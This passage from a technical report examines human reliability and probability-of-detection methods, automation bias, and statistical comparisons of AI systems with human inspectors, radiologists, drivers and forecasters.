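The result also applies only to flaws like those in the test. Large flaws are easier to see than small ones, so engineers often fit a curve for the probability of detecting a flaw of size $a$:

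$$\mathrm{POD}(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln a)}}.$$

Analysts estimate the curve's parameters, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, from the hits and misses, and then report the flaw size at which they are 95% confident that the probability of detection reaches 90%. A plant can compare this size with that of the smallest flaw that threatens the weld. The curve uses the data from all flaw sizes at once, but it assumes that detection improves smoothly with size. This assumption may fail for a long, tight crack that barely shows on film.

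Candidates also know that many of the welds in the test have flaws. At a plant, perhaps 1 weld in 100 has a flaw that matters, and the factory studies found that detection rates were lowest when flaws were rare. An inspector might find 29 out of 29 flaws in the examination and do much worse in the sixth week of an outage. Airport security has the same problem, and some airports address it by inserting false images of weapons among the images of real luggage. A weld plant could likewise mix films with known flaws into the inspector's ordinary work to measure the miss rate under working conditions, which neither the certificate nor the handbook provides.

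### Scoring the experts' own probabilities

Many HEPs rest on expert judgement, so the experts need testing too. The mathematician Roger Cooke described his method for this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert answers "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows but the expert does not. For each question the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If the expert's uncertainty is well judged, 5% of the true answers will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that.

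The analyst compares these expected shares $p_i$ with the observed shares $s_i$ over $N$ questions by computing

$$2N \sum_i s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance, which the analyst approximates with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 seed questions, three experts might score as follows:

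| True answers in the four ranges | Outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 of 20 | 1.0 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.00014 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke adds a score for information, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions using these weights. Calibration affects the weights most, because it can vary by a factor of thousands while information usually varies much less. The expert in the last row would have almost no influence, however narrow the ranges.

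The score depends on the number of questions. With only 4 seed questions, one true answer in each range would score 0.25, even though this pattern is as bad as the one in the last row of the table. Everyone therefore has to answer the same, sufficiently large set of questions.

Critics, including the decision analyst Robert Clemen, have asked whether weighting experts by their answers to seed questions works better than a plain average on other questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) tested this by scoring experts on some of the seed questions and predicting the rest. The weighted combination beat the plain average in 26 of 33 studies, which is good evidence for questions that resemble the seeds. For HEPs, the analyst has to find such seeds, and simulator counts are the obvious source. She could ask each expert how many of 14 crews missed the limit in the basic tube-burst scenario, and how many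 in the complex one. But the error rates in those scenarios were 7% and 50%, and an expert who judges such rates well may still be unable to tell whether a rate is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

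## Whether methods made for people can be applied to machines

Nuclear plants rely on human operators even though the estimates of how often they fail come from old handbooks, small simulator studies and expert judgement. A supplier might ask why a machine should need better evidence. Adelard's remark in its 2021 study for ONR that learned systems will be uncertain in their performance "just as people are" could be the start of such an argument:

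1. People's performance is uncertain.
2. Plants accept people in safety roles anyway, on the basis of task analysis, the context of the work and limited data.
3. AI systems are uncertain in a similar way.
4. So regulators can assess AI systems in a similar way.

Adelard did not draw this conclusion. It asked for metrics of uncertainty and benchmarks, which regulators hardly use for people.

People are unreliable, and some factory inspectors found only 30% of defects. The account of why plants accept them is accurate but omits that inspectors work beside colleagues, retake tests and answer for their mistakes. The methods for assessing human reliability are also weak, and a regulator who applied one to a neural network could expect the same tenfold differences between teams of analysts. But the argument for applying these methods to machines depends mainly on whether machines are uncertain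 in a similar way to people.

### What an examination shows about a machine

When a candidate finds 29 flaws out of 29, her examiners can assume, from what they know about other people, that she can tell a weld from a label on the film and would ask for help if the film looked unlike any she had seen. The test did not measure either of these things. A short test can predict a person's work because people who pass it tend to share many other abilities and to fail in familiar ways.

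A network may get the same 29 answers right by a method that no person would use. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A network trained on images from two hospital systems had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from the same systems, but 0.82 on images from a third. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from one of the two systems and 1% from the other, and networks could tell which system an image came from with over 99.9% accuracy. A network could therefore score well partly by recognising the hospital system. Medical examiners do not check for this because no human candidate would diagnose pneumonia that way.

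Adelard warned in 2021 that learned systems can fail in new ways that are harder to predict than the failures of conventional computers or people. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) finds more resemblance to people, at least for agents built on generative AI, and connects their weaknesses to established human safety errors. Some resemblance is plausible because language models learn from human writing, and the shared weaknesses give testers a useful list of failures to look for. But an examination can work as well for a machine as it does for people only if the machine also has few failures that people lack, and a list of shared weaknesses is no evidence of that.

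### Identical copies and repeated tests

Copies of a network are the same function, so they don't differ from one another as human inspectors do in eyesight, training and experience. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, expect no individual variation within a fleet of automated vehicles, although its operator's hardware and software policies can affect how consistently the vehicles perform.

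Suppose a new type of flaw appears at 100 plants. If each plant has one inspector, and each inspector independently has a 1% chance of not recognising the flaw, one plant will be affected on average, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. If all 100 plants use the same network, and there is a 1% chance that it cannot recognise the flaw, the average is still one plant, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 are affected at once. Real inspectors are less independent than this example assumes, since many take the same courses, but they are still less likely to all miss the same flaw than copies of one network are.

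This also changes what an error probability means. The bounds on a THERP value include variation between people, which averages out over a large workforce. For copies of one network, nearly all the uncertainty comes from not knowing how often that one network fails, as with system B, which either never failed or failed on 2% of demands.

Identical copies are easier to assess, though. If 100 plants each test their copy on 30 flawed welds, with similar imaging equipment and no misses, the combined 3,000 results support a limit of 1 miss in 1,000. The same tests on 100 inspectors would give only 30 results for each inspector, which support a limit of about 1 miss in 10.

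Long tests are also more practical with a network than with a person. An inspector who spends five minutes on each film would need more than six working weeks to read 3,000, and would tire and learn along the way. The network can read them all in one session without changing. Analysts developed human reliability methods partly because they could not test people this way, so using those methods on a machine would mean giving up available evidence.

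The advantage depends on freezing the system. Adelard assumed in 2026 that nuclear systems would not learn in use, because showing that every possible change was safe would probably be infeasible. Skogstad and colleagues argue that users who want an AI system's full capabilities must let it learn and change, and that any analysis of it will then quickly go out of date. If both are right, a plant has to choose between a more capable system and one it can assess. For a task as narrow as reading radiographs, the frozen network seems the better choice.

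Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, similarly suggests treating machine-learning algorithms in many ways as deterministic software, since developers can to some extent check that the same input gives the same output. Bye is more doubtful about language models. A developer may be pleased with 94% correct answers, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. In Bye's view, the safety requirements should stay the same whatever technology the system uses.

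### Human-factors principles applied to a machine

Adelard compared AI systems with people in detail in 2021. It suggested that if AI systems came to learn a wide range of behaviours and make complex decisions independently, regulating them as if they were people might be more helpful than regulating them as complicated gadgets. This could matter most when a system replaces someone with a specific qualification, as the weld network would.

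Adelard imagined a machine that had completely replaced the human operators, and went through ONR's human-factors principles one by one. These are some of its results:

| Principle for people | Adelard's version for a machine |
|---|---|
| Analyse every task important to safety | Still applies, but engineering tests may provide the evidence |
| Design workspaces that support reliable work | Add signs, rails and barriers that a robot can easily detect |
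| Make sure staff are competent | Demonstrate competence by engineering tests, and keep checking performance |
| Provide procedures that support reliable work | Provide monitors to assist or police a robot |
| Have enough competent staff | Have enough systems, including redundant ones |
| Make sure staff are fit for duty | Check that the system is fit for any new task |
| Analyse human reliability | Understand how the system fails and how likely each failure is |

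Some of the translations are useful. The one about workspaces, for example, suggests changing the plant to suit the robot. Adelard also asked what fatigue would mean for a machine. It might mean that a system with too many tasks at once loses track of its situation, so the system should be able to give a warning before its workload exceeds the limit.

One principle, that designers should depend as little as possible on human action to keep a plant safe, did not clearly carry over. Adelard suspected that it rests on an unstated assumption that engineered systems are more reliable than people. If designers cannot show that a learned system is at least as good as the person it replaces, they may have reason to keep the person, contrary to the principle.

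Adelard called the exercise speculative and concluded that similar engineering principles might be more appropriate in a real analysis. A possible reason, judging from the table, is that the human terms add little once "competence" means passing engineering tests and "human reliability" means the likelihood of each failure. The terms can also mislead, because a redundant copy of the same network, unlike an extra inspector, misses the same flaws as the first.

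### Error probabilities and shaping factors for AI systems

Since 2024, several researchers have proposed extending human reliability analysis to AI. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations*, go furthest in giving the machine performance-shaping factors of its own. They start from factors that analysts use for control-room crews and look for equivalents in an automated driving system:

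| Factor for the human driver | Equivalent for the automated driver |
|---|---|
| Attention | How the system divides its computing resources between tasks |
| Alertness and fatigue | Condition of sensors and software; available energy, memory and processing capacity |
| Knowledge and experience | "System maturity": exposure to data, test results and the range of approved conditions |
| Bias | Limits of the training data, algorithms and sensors |
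| Risk tolerance | Learned driving behaviour and built-in safety margins |
| Stress | None |

They give no error probabilities and say that researchers still have to collect the data. They expect some factors, such as computing load, to be easy to track in operation, but expect factors fixed during design, such as system maturity, to be hard to quantify. In their 2025 paper, which applies the approach to vehicles with remote human supervisors, they add that limited data make validation difficult.

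Other proposals also lack measurements of the machine. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, which Jafarli and Al-Douri presented at a conference in July 2026, analyses the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX as a case of conflict between people and AI. It calculates error probabilities only for the pilots. For example, high stress and poor attention raised the chance of one kind of incorrect operation from 0.00029 to 0.0008. It leaves the failure modes and error probabilities of AI systems to future work. The aircraft's software was conventional, not AI, and acted on data from a faulty sensor. The consultancy Human Reliability proposes extending SHERPA, a method of predicting human errors, so that its task analysis, failure modes and shaping factors cover AI explicitly.

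Skogstad and colleagues consider how to fit AI into the factors in existing methods. An analyst could count a poor AI system as a poor display, extra complexity or a lack of training, which changes the estimated error probability of the person using the system. They warn that the values in these methods were not set with AI in mind, and would prefer new task types and factors if analysts keep using such methods. Data on human performance have their own problems, but they exist, as in the NRC's collection for IDHEAS.

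Shaping factors may nevertheless suit machines better than people, provided that analysts measure their effects instead of borrowing multipliers. Testers could run the weld network on films covering all eight combinations of grain, low contrast and thick plate. With 1,000 flawed welds in each group, they would see whether the effects add or multiply, which analysts have never settled for human crews. Testers could simulate grain and low contrast on existing films, but they would need real flaws in thick plate and would have to repeat the work after retraining the network.

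### When a person checks the machine

In many proposed uses a person checks the machine's work, and the plant needs to know how often both fail. If $M$ means that the machine misses a flaw and $H$ that the person misses it, then

$$P(M \text{ and } H) = P(M) \times P(H \mid M).$$

The last term is the chance that the person misses a flaw given that the machine has missed it. It equals the person's ordinary miss rate only if the two failures are independent.

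Suppose the network misses 5% of flaws and the inspector misses 10%, which is the THERP handbook's figure for overlooking an error in a routine check with a written procedure. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.5% of flaws. The handbook also has formulas for five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. They come from judgement about people, so their use here is only an illustration. With $h$ as the inspector's ordinary miss rate, they give:

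| Dependence | $P(H \mid M)$ | Value for $h = 0.1$ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $h$ | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Low | $(1+19h)/20$ | 0.145 | 0.007 |
| Moderate | $(1+6h)/7$ | 0.23 | 0.011 |
| High | $(1+h)/2$ | 0.55 | 0.028 |
| Complete | $1$ | 1 | 0.050 |

However skilled the person is, she fails to catch at least one in seven of the machine's misses at moderate dependence, and at least half at high dependence.

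Some dependence can arise even if the inspector never sees the network's answer, because some flaws are hard for both. If $m(x)$ and $h(x)$ are the two miss rates for flaws of type $x$, and $\bar m$ and $\bar h$ are their averages, the joint miss rate is

$$E[m(x)\,h(x)] = \bar m\,\bar h + \mathrm{Cov}(m, h).$$

Suppose 10% of flaws are faint. The network misses 41% of the faint flaws and 1% of the rest, while the inspector misses 55% of the faint flaws and 5% of the rest. Their average miss rates are still 5% and 10%, but 2.3% of flaws are missed by both, almost five times the 0.5% expected if their misses were independent.

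If the flaws that are hard for the network are easy for people, the covariance is negative. Suppose the inspector misses only 1% of the flaws that are hard for the network and 11% of the rest. Her average is unchanged, but only 0.14% of flaws are now missed by both her and the network. Unfamiliar patterns of failure can therefore make a machine more useful alongside a person, even though they also make an examination a poor guide to the machine's work.

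In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) relies on this possibility to criticise safety benchmarks that test AI alone. Radpour focuses on a laboratory-safety benchmark whose creators judged models unsafe for failing to identify 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that if a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%, together they miss only $0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$. If the researcher spots only half on a night shift, they miss 15%.

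The criticism is fair, since a mediocre checker can be valuable. But the multiplication assumes that their errors are independent, while Radpour also calls correlated errors "the most dangerous regime". Under the THERP formula for high dependence, the pair would miss 18% of hazards, which is 2 percentage points better than the researcher alone instead of 14. Even if the researcher acts on every hazard the assistant flags, the assistant helps only if she misses less than two thirds of the hazards it doesn't flag. If she comes to rely on it and misses 80% of those, the pair misses 24% of all hazards, compared with the 20% she misses without help.

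The amount of checking also matters. ONR's sandbox report describes a workflow in which a radiographer reviews only a sample of the network's decisions. Reviewing a random 10% of the welds would lower the miss rate only from 5% to 4.55%, even if her misses were independent of the network's.

### Do people check less when a machine advises them?

Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. A person may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its wrong advice despite other evidence. The first kind of error matters more when the network has wrongly cleared a weld.

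Mammography is a close parallel, because computer aids have marked suspicious areas for radiologists since the 1990s. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 cases with computer prompts and gave 19 other readers the same cases without prompts. The prompts were wrong for half of the cancers. Readers with prompts found fewer cancers on average, and the difference was greatest where the computer had failed to mark the cancer correctly. Aids rarely fail this often, and the two groups of readers may have differed in skill.

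Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) avoided the second problem in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. They reanalysed a study in which 50 readers each read 180 mammograms with and without an aid, and the aid had no significant average effect. It raised detection of the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less discriminating readers, but lowered detection of the difficult ones by 14.5 points for the 6 best. Six readers is a small group, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. Still, the result shows that an average effect near zero can hide a decline in performance among the people a plant would most want as checkers.

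A newer experiment found a much larger effect. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested diagnostic category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied the older aids in ordinary US practice, among more than 300,000 women, and found no benefit. Radiologists detected 85% of cancers with an aid and 87% without one.

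*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) collects evidence from other fields. In a randomised study of clinicians, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice made no significant difference. In cockpit simulations, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, although they had said they would not. Teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag.

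There is also contrary evidence. In a trial on chest pain, help from GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy from 47% to 65% in one group of patients and from 63% to 80% in another. Experts are generally less susceptible than novices. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. If the benefits and harms in the study of clinicians could simply be averaged, AI advice would do net harm only when more than about a fifth of it was flawed.

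That average is the right figure for deciding whether to give clinicians the tool, but it does not measure the inspector's value as a safeguard, which depends on the cases where the machine is wrong. Stein puts the question for safety reviewers as "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" The studies suggest that $P(H \mid M)$ is often higher than a person's ordinary miss rate, but the size of the effect varies too much for a figure from them to be used for welds.

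The probability of human error may also rise over time. Skogstad and colleagues describe how people gradually trust a system more, react more slowly and finally supervise it only in name. They warn that analysts will easily be too optimistic about someone who rarely has to act. Bye thinks human reliability methods can still cover the human role, because it matters how people relate to the technology, not how engineers built it. That seems right for identifying errors, but an error probability measured in an inspector's first month with the network may be too low by her second year.

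To keep operators alert, Bye suggests mixing good and bad advice from a language model at random, which he calls a wild idea. A weld plant could more safely mix known flaws into the inspector's ordinary work, using films of flaws that the frozen network misses and marking them "clear" as usual. If the network misses 5% of flaws, a test on 1,000 flawed welds would supply about 50 such films. The plant would have to spread them out to keep flaws rare. If the inspector missed 12 of the 50, the estimate of $P(H \mid M)$ would be 24%, with a margin of about 12 points. That would be precise enough to rule out both independence, at 10%, and high dependence, at 55%.

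## Measured comparisons of machines with people

A plant considering replacing an inspector with a network needs to know which misses more flaws, and by how much. Suppose both read the same films, and the network catches 90% of the flaws while the inspector catches 85%. The plant can't conclude much from that, because the inspector may be a trainee or may have read the films at the end of a long shift, and a colleague might have caught 93%.

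### What a fair comparison needs

The plant has to specify which inspectors the network should match, such as its own staff or all certified inspectors. It should then test the network and the inspectors on the same flaws under real working conditions, with enough inspectors to see how much they differ from one another. It should report an interval for the difference between the network and the inspectors, because two separate scores don't show how uncertain that difference is.

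If $J$ inspectors all read the same $I$ flaws, the variance of the difference $D$ between the network's detection rate and the inspectors' average is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{IJ}.$$

$\sigma_F$ is how much the gap between the network and a typical inspector varies from flaw to flaw, $\sigma_R$ is how much detection rates vary between inspectors, and $\sigma_E$ covers all other variation, such as that from lapses of attention. Suppose these are 40, 6 and 30 percentage points, and five inspectors read 200 flaws. The standard error is then 4 points, so the network's 5-point lead is well within the margin of error of about 8 points. With an unlimited supply of flaws the standard error would still be 2.7 points, and only more inspectors would reduce it. If the plant wants to compare the network with only these five inspectors,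 the term for inspectors drops out and the margin falls to about 6 points.

Developers of AI benchmarks often publish a human baseline, a measured human score on the same task, but say little about how they got it. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 include a human baseline, but only one of the 49 states a time limit and only one gives the screen resolution.

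*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it should report the number of human participants, their results and any important differences between the human test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why and offer another reference point. They should also justify using a human figure that is not an average or the same kind of figure as the model's, because the choice of figure can change the result of the comparison. For example, if inspectors' detection rates average 85% with a standard deviation of 6 points, the best of ten will typically detect about 94%, so a network that detects 90% would do better than the average inspector but worse than the best one.

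### Several inspectors, the same films

Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, had several people read the same weld images. They used a physics simulator to produce X-ray images with a total of 105 cracks, between zero and three in each image. Five inspectors went through the whole set twice, about a week apart, in a new random order each time. The statistical model assumes that each inspection has a threshold, the depth at which the inspector would just detect the crack:

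$$Y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \delta_j + \gamma_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}.$$

Inspector $j$ catches crack $i$ on viewing $k$ if the crack is at least $Y_{ijk}$ deep. The typical threshold is $\mu$. The other terms are the extra difficulty of the crack ($\tau_i$), the inspector's general weakness ($\delta_j$), any trouble this inspector has with this crack ($\gamma_{ij}$) and variation from one viewing to the next ($\epsilon_{ijk}$). If all of these follow normal distributions, the chance that a random inspector detects a random crack of depth $x$ is

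$$\mathrm{POD}(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s^2$ is the sum of the variances of the four random terms.

Differences between cracks were the largest source of variation, partly because a crack that is easy to see in thin metal can be invisible in thick metal. The inspectors also differed appreciably, but two of the five were inexperienced and did worse, so the spread among them may not resemble the spread among a plant's certified staff.

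A plant could add a network to Xia and colleagues' design as a sixth reader, though they did not test one. A frozen network would give the same result each time it was shown the same image. It would need its own fixed term in the statistical model, since it isn't a random draw from the population of inspectors. If it had been trained on images from the same simulator, it would have an unfair advantage.

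Inspectors missed far more cracks when each could adjust the display, so Xia and colleagues repeated the test with controlled settings. The detector records about 65,000 shades of grey but a monitor shows only 256, so an inspector can see only the part of the range that the settings bring out, while a network can use all of it. Limiting the network to 256 shades would make the comparison more equal but less informative for the plant, which would never use the network that way. To decide whether to replace inspectors with the network, the plant should test each with the equipment and time they would have on the job.

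*Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) uses detection curves to compare human and machine inspectors on ultrasonic scans. The usual summary of such a curve is the flaw size for 90% detection at 95% confidence. This figure is poor for comparisons because it depends on the amount of testing as well as on ability. If an inspector and a network are equally good, but the inspector was tested on 100 flaws and the network on 10,000, the network will usually get the better figure because its confidence band is narrower. A fair comparison needs both curves, a confidence interval for the difference between them, and both false-alarm rates.

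### Mammography

Reading mammograms is much like inspecting welds, since most images show no problem and years may pass before anyone discovers a miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares Google's mammography system with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the radiologists, and correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the radiologists. The published figures imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, so in a group that size the system found nearly two more cancers than the radiologists and raised about nine more false alarms.

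Both detection rates look low, probably because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted later cancers as misses. When they ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the inputs had shifted and its threshold needed recalibrating.

A reader who flags more images will find more cancers, so it helps to compare AI systems and radiologists at the same false-alarm rate. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* does this with 13,896 examinations, including 1,254 from women with cancer. When the AI system's threshold was set so that it cleared the same share of healthy women as the first radiologist (97.6%), it detected 68.3% of the cancers and the radiologist detected 68.6%. Studies of archived examinations may slightly favour the radiologists, because doctors investigated the women whom radiologists had recalled, while a cancer that only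 the software would have flagged is recorded only if it was found later.

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods of reading mammograms. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists advice. The results apply to the combination of software, radiologists and sorting rule, because the trial did not test the software alone against radiologists.

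Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The AI-supported group had 12% fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), but the difference was not statistically significant. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

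The detection percentages depend on two counts. If screening finds $S$ cancers and another $I$ appear before the next screening, sensitivity is

$$\frac{S}{S+I}.$$

Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, so the sensitivities imply about 1.55 and 1.78 interval cancers per 1,000. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra detections. With about 53,000 women in each group, these rates amount to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 94 without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

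Most of the extra detections were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit to patients rather than of finding harmless disease. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a less conclusive early analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the ratio of detection rates was 1.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.5.

### Driving

Crash records offer a much larger human population. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared the driverless taxis of Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024. They left out motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use. These are the crashes per million miles:

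| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo's total rate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, and the human total rate on about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate is 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Austin's figure is based on only two Waymo crashes, so very little can be concluded from it.

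Waymo drove a larger share of its miles than human drivers did in San Francisco, where the human crash rate is low. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles gives about 3.8 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate is 67% lower instead of 68%. The mix of streets within each city could matter more. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no data on mileage by speed limit, so they could not correct for this.

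The hardest problem in comparing automated vehicles with human drivers is deciding which crashes to count. Until 2025, US rules required operators to report almost any contact with an automated vehicle, whereas people never reported more than half of the country's 2019 crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the operators' accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Even with the "maybe" cases included, they excluded 78% of the crashes.

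This judgement is subjective, but Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they left out. A smaller error is plausible. The police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not worth reporting, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the rest. These percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement in the whole sample, more than the 159 the researchers counted, although the researchers take them as a sign that they counted too many. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, Waymo's rate of crashes with police involvement is about 59% lower than the human rate.

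Injury rates are also hard to compare, because a driverless car can be empty and so have no occupants to injure. Waymo's rate of crashes with a known injury was 81% lower than the human rate, but about half of its cars in the counted crashes had nobody inside. Its rate was 75% lower when crashes with unknown injuries were included. If crashes of empty cars had fallen into either category as often as crashes of occupied cars did, its rate would have been about 66% lower.

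Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between automated and human crashes. Jang compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data, so the comparison can include operators that do not publish it. Automated vehicles had relatively few single-vehicle crashes and few crashes while turning across traffic. In rear-end crashes, they were seldom the vehicle behind.

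Jang also found that towing is a misleading sign of crash severity. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159, because operators recover any car that cannot continue by itself. Counting every tow makes reversing crashes look ten times as common among automated vehicles as among human drivers, but the excess disappears when only tows of the other vehicle are counted.

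According to Jang, a 2025 journal article by Waymo's own researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections, which fits the shortage of turning crashes. Waymo's cars are newer than average, which could also contribute to the reductions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that also compared Waymo with recent human-driven cars. Against these cars, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury, almost the same as against all cars. Liability claims depend on blame as well as on crashes, so these reductions are not directly comparable with the 68%.

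These results establish little about deaths. Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, but at the human rate for the same places, the expected number is only about 1.1, and the chance of having none is about one in three. To show at 95% confidence that their fatal crash rate is no worse than the human rate, the cars would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

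That distance is half of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles because the human benchmark is twice as high. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the national rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, while human drivers in these cities had 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. The city figure excludes motorways and can count several vehicles for one crash. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. At the city rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 4.4 fatal crashes over that distance. Even if Waymo had had only one, the ratio of its rate to the human rate could be from under 0.01 to about 1.3.

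### The driver that the law has in mind

The human rate in these studies includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a measure of how people actually drive, but add that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe".

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The average crash rate is relevant to the second aim. The first resembles the test for careless driving in British criminal law, where a court decides whether someone's driving fell below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that test to a single manoeuvre, but the test doesn't provide a crash rate for statistical comparison. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is more specific, with guidance that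 includes a model driver who begins to brake 0.75 seconds after recognising a danger.

As a rough calculation, if careful and competent drivers crash half as often as the average driver, Waymo's crash rate is 0.64 times theirs, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.80. Waymo would do worse than them only if their rate were below about a third of the average. That would be a demanding standard, since even careful drivers cannot prevent others from running into them. A weld plant must likewise choose whether to compare a machine with inspectors as they work in the sixth week of an outage or with inspectors who follow the procedure perfectly.

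### Forecasting and office work

Forecasting allows an unusually clean comparison, because people and machines can answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could be about 6 points in either direction. Neither side has a demonstrated lead, but the result rules out a gap as large as the one in the second quarter of 2025, when the bots trailed by 20 points.

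A comparison must define both the machine side and the human side. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches much the same conclusion from a separate benchmark, which compares models with "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The company Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, but admits the sample is small. It also cites large leads for professional forecasters on Metaculus, but the results for spring and summer 2026 no longer support that claim.

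Office work rarely has a right answer to check against, so somebody has to grade it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six models did on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so the result depends partly on which people the models are compared with.

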